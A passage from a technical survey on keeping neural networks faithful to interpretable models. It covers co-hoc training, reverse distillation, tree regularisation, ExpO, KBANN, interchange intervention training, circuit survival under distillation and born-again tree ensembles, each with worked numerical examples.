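| Co-hoc | 0.7816 | 0.9194 | 0.8036 | 0.9484 | 0.7743 | 0.8572 |

The fidelity figures are also AUCs, calculated with one model's outputs in place of the truth, so a fidelity of 0.9194 does not mean that the models agree on 92% of cases. Suppose a network's predicted probability of repayment is always 0.1 below the interpretable model's. The two models rank applicants identically, so fidelity measured this way is 1. But if the bank approves anyone above 0.5, the models disagree about every applicant the interpretable model scores between 0.5 and 0.6. The bound relating accuracy to fidelity requires an agreement rate, so it can't be applied to these figures.

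Fidelity clearly improved, rising by 0.05 to 0.09 in every comparison with the plain opaque model, but the gains in accuracy are much less certain. Acun and Nasraoui also trained models with λ = 0.01, where the guidance should barely matter. These models had an AUC of 0.784 on MovieLens 100k, compared with 0.778 for the plain model, and 0.759 on HELOC, compared with 0.770. Something other than the guidance evidently changed the AUC by 0.006 to 0.011, more than co-hoc's gains of 0.003 and 0.004 on these datasets. However, the AUC on HELOC rose steadily as λ increased, so the simple model may have kept the opaque one from overfitting there.

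### How much of the opaque model's advantage survives

On MovieLens 1M, the plain opaque model's AUC was only 0.0196 higher than the interpretable model's. Co-hoc training kept 79% of that advantage with λ = 0.5 but only 21% with λ = 1, where fidelity reached 0.987. Acun and Nasraoui describe accuracy as relatively stable as λ increases, which is true in absolute terms because the two models' AUCs were close to begin with.

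The same thing happened in a later test on robots. In *Enhancing Robotic Grasp Failure Prediction Using A Pre-hoc Explainability Framework*, Acun, Ashary and colleagues predicted whether a simulated three-fingered hand would keep a stable grip on a ball, using about 54,000 records of its joints' position, speed and effort. The interpretable model's AUC was 0.808.

| Strength of guidance | AUC | Share of the opaque model's advantage kept | Fidelity (AUC) |
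| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.834 | 100% | 0.753 |
| Weak | 0.833 | 95% | 0.786 |
| Medium | 0.824 | 62% | 0.872 |
| Strong | 0.812 | 15% | 0.956 |

The strongest setting, which Acun and colleagues say reduces performance only modestly, gives an AUC of 0.812. The logistic regression alone reaches 0.808 and its explanation is exact, so someone who accepts 0.812 could use the regression instead.

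The paper contains two opposite interpretations of the largest coefficient in its example explanation. This coefficient is for the effort in one joint of the third finger, and it is positive. The model's positive class is a stable grip, so more effort there should predict a better hold, which matches one passage. In the paper's summary, however, this effort is described as contributing greatly to failure. People can misread a coefficient's sign even in a linear model, which is among the easiest kinds of model to interpret.

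### When the opaque model corrects the interpretable one

Wherever the opaque model corrects the interpretable model's decision, the interpretable explanation gives the wrong output. Changing λ changes where this happens but doesn't eliminate it.

Suppose the bank's tree gives a certain group of applicants a 0.3 probability of repaying, but 60% of them actually repay. If the network can tell this group apart from everyone else, minimising the misfit and the Jensen-Shannon term gives these results:

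| λ | Network's probability | Network's decision | Tree's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60 | Approve | Reject |
| 1 | 0.54 | Approve | Reject |
| 3 | 0.47 | Reject | Reject |

At λ = 1, the network approves the group that the tree wrongly rejects, so the tree's reasons don't explain the network's decision. At λ = 3, the tree's reasons fit the decision again, but only because the network reproduces the tree's mistake, and the bank rejects a group in which most people would have repaid.

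For this group, the missing explanation does little harm, since people who get a loan rarely ask why. It is a bigger problem for applicants whom the tree would approve but the network rejects, because they will want reasons for the rejection and the tree's explanation can only support approval.

The penalty also compares only outputs, so a network that matches the tree's outputs may still rely on different facts. A simple first check for a factorization machine would be to compare its linear coefficients with the logistic regression's.

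### Adjusting the explanation for each case

In their 2025 paper, Acun and Nasraoui extend the method to single cases. During training, the Jensen-Shannon term covers each case's nearest neighbours. For each new case, they then fine-tune a copy of the interpretable model to match the opaque model on nearby training cases, and use the copy's coefficients as the explanation.

In this paper, the adjusted model made the same decision as the opaque one for 82.7% of HELOC applicants after pre-hoc training and 83.0% after co-hoc training, compared with 60.8% for LIME. An explanation for one applicant took 0.011 seconds, compared with 0.38 seconds for LIME. *Optimizing Local Explainability in Robotic Grasp Failure Prediction* (2025) reports 91.7% agreement for the robot hand, compared with 70.0% for LIME.

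LIME's scores are surprisingly low for a method that approximates the opaque model around each case. With two possible answers, 60.8% is not far above chance, and a better-tuned version might have done much better. Even at 83% agreement, about one applicant in six would get an explanation for the wrong decision.

Fine-tuning the interpretable model to fit the opaque one also turns it into a single-case surrogate that starts from the old model. The bank could no longer say that the reasons its officers know are still true.

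### Using the simple model only as a starting point

Hospitals and insurers have a practical reason to start with simple models, because these are hard to outperform on their data. *Deep Contextual Clinical Prediction with Reverse Distillation* (Kodialam, Boiarsky and colleagues, 2020) uses the insurance records of 121,593 older Americans, which contain 37,004 different codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and types of doctor. The paper starts with a linear model whose inputs record whether each code appears in each of five periods before the prediction date. A strong penalty sets most of the model's coefficients to zero.

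Kodialam and colleagues first trained a deep network to imitate this model, with no true outcomes involved. They call this reverse distillation, because the simple model is the teacher. The loss for each patient is

loss = −c × g × ln f − (1 − g) × ln(1 − f)

where g is the linear model's probability, f is the network's, and c is the number of patients without the outcome divided by the number with it. The factor c makes rare outcomes count for more, and it has a side effect. The loss is smallest not at f = g but at

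f = c × g / (c × g + 1 − g)

If one patient in 20 dies, c is 19, and a patient with g = 0.05 gets a target of f = 0.5. So the network learns to rank patients in the same order as the linear model, but to give them much higher probabilities.

Next they trained the network on true outcomes, with an optional second term in the loss, weighted by α, that pulled the network towards the linear model. Cross-validation selected α = 0 in every experiment. Starting from the linear model was useful, but keeping the network close to it afterwards never improved the predictions.

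The resulting network predicted death within six months, surgery and hospitalisation significantly more accurately than the linear model and earlier deep networks. Kodialam and colleagues say reverse distillation was a main cause of the improvement. They suggest that it directs the network towards features doctors already know to be meaningful, much as the penalty on the linear model selects a few useful codes.

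When α is zero, though, nothing in the loss keeps the network close to the linear model's reasoning. Kodialam and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large version of their network could reproduce the linear model exactly, but they point out that training may not find the weights that do this.

They therefore also look for traces of the linear model inside the trained network. For each value in the network's second-to-last layer, they record whether it is positive or negative for every test patient, then correlate this with each of the linear model's features, such as whether a patient had a certain diagnosis in the past month. A high correlation shows that information about the diagnosis is still present near the output, but not that the network uses it as the linear model did, with the same sign and a similar weight.

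### Adding a learned correction

Another option is to keep the simple model inside the new one. Wüthrich and Merz proposed this for insurance pricing in 2019, under the name combined actuarial neural network. Insurers often use generalized linear models in which each fact about a customer multiplies the price by some factor. The combined model multiplies that price by a correction from a neural network:

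price = exp(linear score + network's output) = simple price × correction

Training starts with the fitted simple model and a correction factor of 1, so the network only has to learn what the simple model misses. If the analysts keep the simple model's coefficients fixed, its part of the calculation doesn't change during training. For example, a customer's price of 500 might be the simple model's price of 400, which an employee can explain factor by factor, multiplied by a correction of 1.25 that nobody can explain.

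The factorization machine has a similar structure, since it adds pair terms to a linear score. Acun and Nasraoui could have fixed its linear part to the logistic regression's coefficients and trained only the pair terms. The logistic regression would then have been part of every prediction, instead of a separate model that the factorization machine tends to agree with.

The main advantage is that an employee can see the correction for every customer. If it is 1.02, the simple model accounts for nearly the whole price, but if it is 1.8, the employee knows that the familiar factors leave out something important. An insurer could also limit the correction to a fixed range, such as 0.8 to 1.25, and accept some loss of accuracy.

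But the simple part can be exact and still mislead people about what a fact does to the price. The network receives the same facts as the simple model, and it can cancel their effects. Take a driver aged 24 who is about to turn 25:

| Age | Factor for age in the simple model | Network's correction | Combined effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 1.6 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the simple model, being under 25 raises the price by 60%, but for this driver it makes no difference to the final price. The coefficient correctly describes one step in the calculation but doesn't show how the price would change if the driver were a year older. *Explainable AI by BAPC* fits a surrogate to the correction, but we would still need to know how faithful that surrogate is.

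### Training a network that a small tree can imitate

The methods above try to keep one particular explanation. Analysts who have no old model to preserve can instead train a network so that some simple explanation will fit it. Wu and colleagues did this for decision trees in 2018 with a method they called tree regularisation:

loss = misfit to the true labels + λ × average path length

The path length is the number of tests a case passes through in a tree fitted to the network's predictions. If half of the bank's applicants reach a leaf after one test and half after five, the average path length is 3. The penalty therefore measures how much work a person would need to follow a typical prediction by hand.

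Growing a tree involves abrupt choices, so the penalty doesn't change smoothly with the network's weights. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second small network to estimate the average path length from the main network's weights, and used this estimate in the loss. They had to keep updating the second network as the main network's weights changed. On time series such as hospital records, small trees could imitate the resulting networks, which were more accurate than networks trained with ordinary weight penalties and imitated by equally small trees.

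The penalty counts only tests, so the analysts still have to measure how often the final tree and the network agree. A later version divides the inputs into regions that experts choose and applies the penalty in each one. For example, patients in intensive care can have a different small tree from patients on an ordinary ward.

### Training a network that local linear models can fit

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, apply the same idea to explanations of single cases. Their method, ExpO, penalises a network for being hard to fit with a straight line near each training case. At every training step it does the following:

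1. Draw random points around the case.
2. Run the network on them.
3. Fit a linear model to the network's outputs.
4. Add the average squared error of this fit, times a weight γ, to the loss.

Suppose a network gives otherwise identical applicants aged 35, 40 and 45 risk scores of 25, 20 and 40. The best line through these points has an average squared error of 34.7. If the scores were 22, 28 and 38, the error would be only 0.9. ExpO penalizes this error, which pushes the network towards the second pattern unless the data strongly support the first. Unlike ordinary smoothing, it does not penalize a steep straight line. Plumb and colleagues found that standard penalties on large weights did not make networks easier to explain.

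The linear fit needs at least as many points as there are features, and the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of features. To reduce this computation, Plumb and colleagues also tested a version that varies one randomly chosen feature at a time.

They tried the full version on seven datasets with numerical outcomes, five of which are in the table. Both kinds of error are average squared differences, with the outcome scaled to a variance of 1. LIME's error is the difference between its predictions and the network's near each test case.

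| Dataset | Network's error, plain | Network's error, ExpO | LIME's error, plain | LIME's error, ExpO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel economy | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.041 | 0.011 |
| House prices | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| Wine quality | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 0.0025 |
| Community crime | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.110 | 0.079 |
| Song release year | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.117 | 0.029 |

For house prices, LIME's explanations differed from the plain network's predictions by as much as those predictions differed from the true prices. ExpO cut the explanations' error by more than half and left the network's accuracy about the same. For one randomly chosen house, the version of ExpO that needs less computation reduced LIME's error from 1.15 to 0.02 and the number of non-zero coefficients from 11 to 7. On a task of predicting deaths in hospital, the full version improved the explanations by at least half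 with no effect on accuracy.

This trade-off is better than the one in the robot experiment, probably because ExpO constrains the network less. Pre-hoc training pulls the network towards one fixed model everywhere, while ExpO lets it follow a different line in each neighbourhood as long as it avoids sharp bends. All the improvements were on cases outside the training data. An earlier version of the work, *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019), derives a limit on how much fidelity can differ between training cases and new ones, and relates that limit to how much the network's output varies locally.

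A network that is easy to explain with one kind of model may be hard to explain with another. Plumb and colleagues found that LIME did badly on small decision trees, because a tree's output jumps at each test and a linear model can't fit the jumps. Tree regularisation and ExpO therefore favour different kinds of network, and analysts have to decide what kind of explanation they want before training.

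### Whether people could use ExpO's explanations

Plumb and colleagues also tested whether lower error made the explanations more useful. They recruited 60 people online and asked each to raise a house's predicted price into a target range by changing one feature at a time, much as a rejected applicant might try to work out what to change. After every change, a new LIME explanation showed how much each feature should affect the price. Participants did this for a plain network and an ExpO network side by side, without knowing which was which. The features had no names, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about houses.

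After six participants who seemed to have clicked at random were removed, the remaining 54 averaged 11.45 changes with the plain network and 8.00 with the ExpO network. Of these 54, 28 found the ExpO network's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the plain network's, and 15 had no preference. They split similarly on which explanations better matched how the price actually changed. The task was also easier with the ExpO network for a simple program that followed the explanations mechanically.

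These results are more direct than most in this field because participants predicted how a network would respond to changes and then saw whether they were right. With the plain network, they sometimes pressed a button that should have raised the price, but the price fell.

However, the number of changes depends on more than explanation quality. Some participants preferred the plain network because its larger numbers seemed to get them to the target faster, and Plumb and colleagues think they benefited from its erratic jumps. The two networks also respond differently to the same change, so one could be easier to steer for reasons unrelated to its explanations. Participants' ratings of how well the explanations matched the price are less affected by this problem, and they favoured ExpO by 26 to 11.

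## Building a known mechanism into a network and keeping it there

The bank's analysts would have to build the old tree's steps into the network to make it rely on the same facts as the tree, and not just match its outputs. They would then have to check that those steps remain after training on real repayment records. They could write the rules directly into the weights, or train the network until its internal values behave like the variables of a simpler model.

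### Writing rules as weights

Towell and Shavlik, in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, turn if-then rules into a network before any training takes place. Their method, KBANN, gives each rule a unit that should be close to 1 when the rule applies and close to 0 when it doesn't. A tree is easy to translate, because every path that ends in "reject" is already a rule. The unit computes

activation = 1 / (1 + e^−(total − threshold))

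where the total adds up the weights of all the conditions that hold. KBANN gives a weight of 4 to each condition that must hold and −4 to each that must not. If P conditions must hold, the threshold is 4 × (P − ½).

Suppose one of the bank's rules rejects applicants whose debts exceed 40% of income and who missed a payment last year, unless they have been customers for ten years. Two conditions must hold, so the threshold is 6. An applicant who meets both and has been a customer for less than ten years gives a total of 8 and an activation of 0.88. Every other combination gives a total of 4 or less and an activation of at most 0.12.

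When several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN adds a unit connected to each rule with a weight of 4 and gives it a threshold of 2, so any one rule can turn it on. KBANN also adds inputs that the rules ignore but an expert thinks might matter, and connects neighbouring layers with weights close to zero. At this point the network gives the same answers as the rules. Ordinary training on labelled examples then adjusts all the weights, including the new ones.

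### How training blurs a rule

Nothing in training keeps the weights at 4 and −4. Suppose that after training on repayment records, the unit's weights are 5.0 for high debts, 2.5 for a missed payment and −1.5 for ten years as a customer. It has also gained a weight of 2.0 for a new job, which is not in the rule, and its threshold is now 5.6.

| Applicant | Does the rule apply? | Activation before training | Activation after training |
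| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High debts, missed payment | Yes | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| High debts, missed payment, ten-year customer | No | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| High debts, new job | No | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| High debts only | No | 0.12 | 0.35 |

The unit still responds to the applicants that the rule describes, but it also responds strongly to people with high debts and a new job who have never missed a payment. A loan officer who read the rule to one of them would be giving a false reason. Intermediate values can also make the network reject an applicant when no rule applies. If two rules' units are both at 0.35, they send 4 × 0.70 = 2.8 to the "reject" unit, which is above its threshold of 2.

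Towell and Shavlik describe an optional penalty on drift, which adds up over all the weights

(w − w₀)² / (1 + (w − w₀)²)

where w₀ is a weight's starting value. The penalty for any one weight levels off at 1. Moving one weight by 4 costs 0.94, while moving four weights by 1 each costs 2.0, so the penalty favours a few large changes over many small ones. That suits someone who wants to read the rules afterwards, since one replaced condition is easier to describe than four slightly altered ones. The experiments in the article don't use it.

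### What happened to the rules about DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on promoters, short stretches of DNA that come just before genes. A biologist's rules required a promoter to have the right letters at two contact sites and the right "conformation", a pattern of letters thought to reflect how the DNA twists. The rules were so strict that none of the 53 promoters among the 106 examples satisfied them.

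They were still a good starting point. With about 15 training examples, KBANN was within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80, while an ordinary network needed more than 50 examples to get equally close to its own final error. With 80 examples, KBANN's error was 7.5%, compared with 14.2% for FOCL, a system that edits rules directly. When Towell and Shavlik kept the connections but randomised the starting weights, the network did no better than an ordinary one, so the connections alone did not produce the advantage.

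The other task was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts unneeded sections out of a gene's message. KBANN again did much better than an ordinary network with few examples, but with the largest training sets the ordinary network's error was about two points lower. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have kept KBANN's network from reaching a very different and better solution. If so, keeping a network close to its initial rules helps to preserve an explanation but lowers accuracy somewhat when data are plentiful.

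Starting from wrong rules can make a network less accurate than starting from none. In the promoter task, reversing 30% of the conditions in the rules made KBANN less accurate than an ordinary network, but adding one irrelevant condition for every two real ones had little effect on its accuracy.

### Reading the rules back out

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, recover rules from the trained network. Their procedure groups each unit's connections by weight, replaces the weights in each group with their average, and deletes groups that make no difference. It then retrains only the thresholds and writes out what remains as rules. For example, a unit might have a threshold of 11, three connections with weights of 6.1 and four with weights of 1.1. One large weight plus all the small ones totals 10.5, below the threshold, while two large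 ones total 12.2, above it. The small weights therefore never matter, so the rule is "at least two of these three conditions", the m-of-n form that TREPAN also uses.

The extracted rules gave the same answers as the networks on 99% of the promoter training examples and 93% of the splice-junction ones. But on the few examples the networks got wrong, the rules gave the same answers only 10% and 31% of the time, respectively. The extraction removes weak connections, which may have caused the errors. The rules are a good replacement for the networks, and were slightly more accurate on splice junctions, but they are of little use for explaining the networks' mistakes, which are often what people want to understand.

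The rules extracted for promoters keep the original requirement for two contact sites but drop the conformation requirement. Other learning methods also made little use of the conformation requirement, so Towell and Shavlik take its absence as evidence against the biological hypothesis behind it. The rules for the contact sites are looser and harder to read than the originals. One adds 3.8 for each of four expected letters, adds or subtracts 3.0 for certain other letters, and applies if the total exceeds 10. Three expected letters are therefore enough, unless one of the wrong letters subtracts 3.0.

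This comparison assumes that the unit once labelled "contact" still represents contact after training. Towell and Shavlik inspected trained networks and found that units usually kept their meanings, but nothing in KBANN guarantees this.

In a harder test, they gave the network slightly wrong rules for a small artificial problem. With seven of the 15 wrong sets of rules, the network could not even fit its training examples. They had hoped it would discard the bad rules and learn as if it had started from random weights, but training got stuck near the bad rules.

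### Alternating between a program and a network

KBANN converts rules into a network and back into rules once, while PROPEL, which Verma and colleagues introduced in 2019 for controllers, repeats a similar cycle many times. PROPEL starts with a short program, such as one that steers a car in proportion to its distance from the middle of the track. It then adds a neural network whose output corrects the program's action, and trains this network by trial and error. Next it searches for a new program that imitates the corrected controller, much as VIPER fits a tree to a network. The new program replaces the old one, and the cycle starts again.

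PROPEL uses the network to search for improvements in small steps, which is hard to do in a space of programs. Each time it returns to a program, it keeps only the improvements the programming language can express. In three control tasks, including car racing in a simulator, PROPEL's programs outperformed those from earlier methods.

The final controller is a program, so its explanation is exact. But PROPEL doesn't try to keep the original explanation, so the steering rule may change in every cycle, and engineers who knew the first program would have to learn the last one. Similarly, the bank would use a network to find a better tree, then have to retrain its loan officers.

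### Training on swapped internal values

Neither method checks whether a network's internal values play the roles that people assign to them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) make that check part of training in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They start with a causal model, here a small program with named variables that each depend on earlier ones. They assign each variable to a part of the network, then train the network so that changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable in the causal model. They call this interchange intervention training.

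Suppose the task is to add three numbers. The causal model first computes S = x₁ + x₂ and then outputs S + x₃. The network has two hidden values:

h₁ = x₁ + a·x₂

h₂ = (1 − a)·x₂ + x₃

Its output is h₁ + h₂, and a is a weight that training can change. The output is correct for every value of a, since the two portions of x₂ always add up to x₂. Training on outputs alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one value of a over another.

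Suppose we assign S to h₁ and take two inputs, a base of (1, 2, 3) and a source of (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, S is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Running the model on the base with the source's S gives 9 + 3 = 12. To make the same swap in the network, we run it on the source, copy the value of h₁, and substitute that value for h₁ while running the network on the base.

| a | h₁ from the source | h₂ from the base | Network's output after the swap | Causal model's output |
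| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 4 | 10.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 12 |

Only a = 1 gives the right answer, because h₁ contains exactly x₁ + x₂ only at that value. The training loss penalises the difference between the last two columns over many pairs of inputs, which pushes a towards 1. Training updates the weights through both runs, because the source run produced the copied value and the base run used it.

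These swaps define one kind of mechanistic faithfulness exactly. For a given assignment of the causal model's variables to parts of the network, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network if every swap produces the same output in both. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that do. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the training loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network.

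They also show that a network can have perfect outputs without a perfect score. One tiny network correctly reports whether two inputs are both true, but gives the wrong answer on 6 of its 32 possible swaps. A single training step on a swap corrects all six.

### How well the built-in variables held up

In one of Geiger and colleagues' tests, each image contains four handwritten digits, and the digit in the top left determines which of the other three is the answer. The causal model has one variable for each digit. The test images show certain digits in positions where those digits never appear in the training images.

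| Training method | Test accuracy | Interchange accuracy on test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus new images made by moving digits around | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange training, but never swapping between positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The last row shows that most of the gain came from training the network on digits in positions where the original images never had them. Interchange training worked only when the researchers also copied values from one position to another, which provided this training. Moving the digits around in the images themselves worked nearly as well.

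A test with pairs of sentences shows more clearly that two versions of a network can give nearly the same answers when a causal model explains only one of them. BERT, a pretrained language model, had to determine whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The causal model first compares the verb phrases and then uses the result to compare the sentences. After training on extra sentence pairs, BERT had almost perfect accuracy on the task but very low interchange accuracy. Interchange training brought both accuracies close to 100%.

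The built-in variables generalized poorly in the remaining task, where a network reads a command and plans a route across a grid. When the route had an unfamiliar length, the best network was right 25.8% of the time and matched the causal model on 8.5% of swaps. So a mechanism that training has built into a network for familiar inputs can be mostly missing on new ones.

People also have to choose which part of the network should hold each variable. In BERT, interchange training worked less well with the verb-phrase comparison assigned to the first few layers than to layer 6 or later. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to forecasting blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, likewise warns that different assignments can give different results.

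In all three of Geiger and colleagues' tasks, the causal model gives the correct answer to every input, so matching it never reduces accuracy. The bank's tree, however, makes mistakes, and a network that responded to every swap as the tree does would repeat them. The analysts could apply the method to only one intermediate variable, such as a rating of the applicant's debts, but they would still need a trustworthy source for the correct decision after each swap.

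### The parts that nobody assigned

Interchange training tests only the parts of the network that people have assigned to a variable. Suppose h₁ holds x₁ + x₂ and h₂ holds x₃, as they should, but the adding network also has two spare units that both copy x₁. The output adds one spare unit and subtracts the other, so they cancel out and every swap of h₁ or h₂ gives the right answer. But on the base input (1, 2, 3), swapping only the unit that the output adds, using its value from an input where x₁ is 4, changes the output from 6 to 9, and no variable in the causal model can account for the change.

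Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found that unassigned parts often had large effects on the output, even in networks that passed every assigned swap in validation. They therefore added a second loss, which penalises the network if swapping an unassigned part's value between two inputs makes the output for the base input incorrect. An unassigned part can still add a constant, but it can't carry information that changes the answer.

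Gupta and colleagues used this stricter training to make 86 small transformers with known circuits. They based 85 of them on programs in RASP, the language whose operations resemble a transformer's. A tool called Tracr can compile such a program into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights are zero, so it doesn't resemble an ordinary trained network. They therefore used the compiled transformer as the causal model and trained a larger one to match it, with up to four attention heads per layer so that some heads could be left out of the circuit. They continued training until both kinds of swap gave the right result on all the validation examples. The finished networks' weights were distributed similarly to those of networks trained in the usual way.

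Researchers can use these transformers to test methods that search for circuits. Two such methods, ACDC and subnetwork probing, did about equally well in an earlier comparison on circuits that people had worked out by hand, but ACDC was clearly better on 16 of the new transformers. ACDC tests connections by intervening on them, while subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. The gradients in these transformers were unusually small, possibly because of the strict training, so part of ACDC's advantage may be specific to the benchmark.

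The known circuits may also be incomplete. When Gupta and colleagues fixed the unassigned parts at their average values, the outputs stayed the same, but setting those parts to zero changed the outputs. The zero test may be unfair, though, because the network may never produce that value. Each transformer also runs only one small algorithm, whereas a language model runs a great many at once.

### Compressing an interpretable layer

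Ordinary distillation trains a smaller copy of a network on the network's outputs alone. If the original has a readable mechanism, the copy can lack it even when their outputs are close.

Korznikov and colleagues tested this on the third layer of their Sparse Transformer. Only 8 of the layer's 8,192 neurons can be active at once, and most have a clear meaning. They trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to reproduce its outputs. The normalised error was 0.078, so the copy accounted for about 92% of the variation in those outputs.

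To match the original neurons to those in the copy, they recorded which neurons in the copy were active whenever a given original neuron was. About 20 neurons accounted for 80% of this activity, so it was fairly concentrated. Conversely, about 150 originals accounted for 80% of what a single neuron in the copy responded to. The two figures are consistent, because there are eight originals for every neuron in the copy, and 8 × 20 = 160, which is close to 150.

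One neuron in the copy, for example, combined four unrelated original neurons. They predicted body parts after "own", verbs after "they", expressions of time after "upon", and "again" or "in" after "together". An accurate description of any one of these four would not be enough to describe the neuron in the copy.

Original neurons that were often active together tended to end up in the same neurons of the copy. For each neuron in the copy, Korznikov and colleagues also averaged the original neurons' weights in proportion to their share in it. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 to the neuron's real weights, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the match. So someone who still has the original layer can partly work out what the copy's neurons contain. These links are based on activity and weights, not on interventions on the copy.

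### Which circuits survived in DistilGPT-2

In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) ask the same question about circuits that researchers already found in a language model. They compare the 12-layer GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a 6-layer student that started from copies of every other GPT-2 layer and then learned from GPT-2's soft labels.

One circuit completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to". GPT-2 ranked the right name, here Mary, above the other name in 94.8% of cases. DistilGPT-2 did so in only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, without testing it, that DistilGPT-2 may rank the name that appears more often higher. In GPT-2, 19 of the circuit's attention heads are in the upper six layers, including the ones that copy the right name to the output. None of DistilGPT-2's heads did this copying.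 Some had attention patterns that correlated well with those of GPT-2's name-copying heads, but they did not focus on the right name.

The other circuit completes dates. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the next two digits should be greater than 32. Here the student did almost as well as its teacher:

| | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
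| Probability given to later years | 0.855 | 0.750 |
| Layer with the largest contribution (counting from 0) | 9 | 4 |

In GPT-2, a head in layer 9 attends to the starting year. A head in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 has almost the same attention pattern, with an average correlation of 0.945. Interventions support the match for an earlier stage of the circuit, where two heads in each model encode the starting year. Faumi and Sumanathilaka ran both models on altered prompts and then restored the original output of one of these heads at a time. This recovered 61% and 56% of the lost probability in GPT-2, and 52% and 47% in DistilGPT-2.

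They describe the later head as a mechanism that the student actively moved into its shallower stack. A simpler explanation may be that the student inherited the head from GPT-2. The student began with copies of GPT-2's layers, and both heads are number 1 in their layers, so the head could have moved down with its layer and survived training. In that case, the experiment is more evidence about how the student started than about distillation. Stanton and colleagues likewise found that a student could copy its teacher faithfully only when it started close to the teacher's weights.

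Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that a circuit survives if its steps fit within the student's depth. They studied only two circuits in one pair of models, which is too little evidence to establish this, and they did not test the whole chain of steps in the date circuit. As they stress, general measures of text prediction would not have revealed which circuit was lost, but a direct test of the name task would have, because the student's answers failed along with its circuit. The Sparse Transformer's layer is more worrying because the outputs gave little sign that anything had changed.

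### Distilling where a model looks

If training a student on the teacher's outputs alone doesn't preserve a mechanism, distillation can also train it on the teacher's internal values. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) does this for a language model that reads hospital discharge summaries and picks diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. The teacher writes each code one character at a time, so each decision can be located at a specific point in the text. At each of these points, Saha Roy removes attention heads, or copies their outputs into a run on another patient's summary, to find the few heads that determine the choice.

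The method, MISTILL, then trains a smaller student on the teacher's written reasoning and adds a loss at the decision points. This loss compares how the two models divide their attention among stretches of text, such as a line in the code list or a sentence in the reasoning. It pools the attention of each model's most important heads, so there is no need to match individual student heads to teacher heads.

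MISTILL had its clearest effect on choices between similar codes. Saha Roy copied the outputs of the student's own most important heads into a run on another patient's summary and measured how much this restored the original choice. For a student from a different model family, the figure was 42% before training, 48 to 53% after ordinary distillation and 77% after MISTILL. The gain disappeared when the training target came from teacher heads that Saha Roy had not selected for their effects. Another student, which already did well on this measure, gained only about three points.

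These students are easier to examine because a few heads account for more of each such choice. They were no better at the coding task than students from ordinary distillation, and Saha Roy does not claim that they run the teacher's algorithm. MISTILL was also tested on two collections in which human coders had marked the evidence for each code. The heads that determine the broad clinical area put more attention on that evidence after MISTILL than after ordinary distillation in 220 of 228 documents in one collection and 260 of 264 in the other. But a preregistered test detected no improvement in how well the students' decisions followed changes in the evidence.

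## How small an accurate approximation can be

A surrogate's size depends on its training method and on the model it imitates, and ranges from a few states in some extracted automata to thousands of nodes in some of VIPER's trees. To see how small a surrogate could be, we can start with the strictest requirement, that it give the same output as the original on every possible input.

### Turning a forest into one identical tree

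A single decision tree can match any random forest exactly. Each test in a forest compares one fact with a threshold, and the thresholds divide applicants into boxes. Each tree in the forest gives the same prediction for everyone in a box, so the forest has one answer per box. With eight facts and three thresholds on each, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 boxes. Neighbouring boxes often have the same answer, so one leaf of the single tree can cover many of them.

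Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, look for the smallest identical tree. For any rectangular block of boxes, the least possible depth is 0 if the forest gives the same answer throughout the block. Otherwise it is

1 + the smallest value, over all possible splits, of max(depth of one side, depth of the other)

The algorithm applies this rule repeatedly and stores each result, because the same block comes up many times. The example above has 100 million blocks, but the algorithm can rule out many without examining them.

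Vidal and colleagues tested the method on forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. The table gives the average number of leaves. For the last column, they took the shallowest exact tree and removed every split that had no training cases on one side.

| Dataset | Forest | Shallowest exact tree | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Shallowest tree after pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
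| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| COMPAS | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
| FICO credit data | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| Pulsars | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 |

The forests are all about the same size, but their smallest exact equivalents range from 12 leaves to 890. The pulsar forest is equivalent to a small tree, so anyone using it could switch to the tree and get the same predictions. Even the smallest exact equivalent of the breast cancer forest is too large for a person to understand.

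Many leaves in the larger trees cover cases that never occur, such as pregnant men. Pruning these leaves changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset. However, a pruned tree is again only an approximation of the forest, because the two may disagree on new cases unlike any in the training data.

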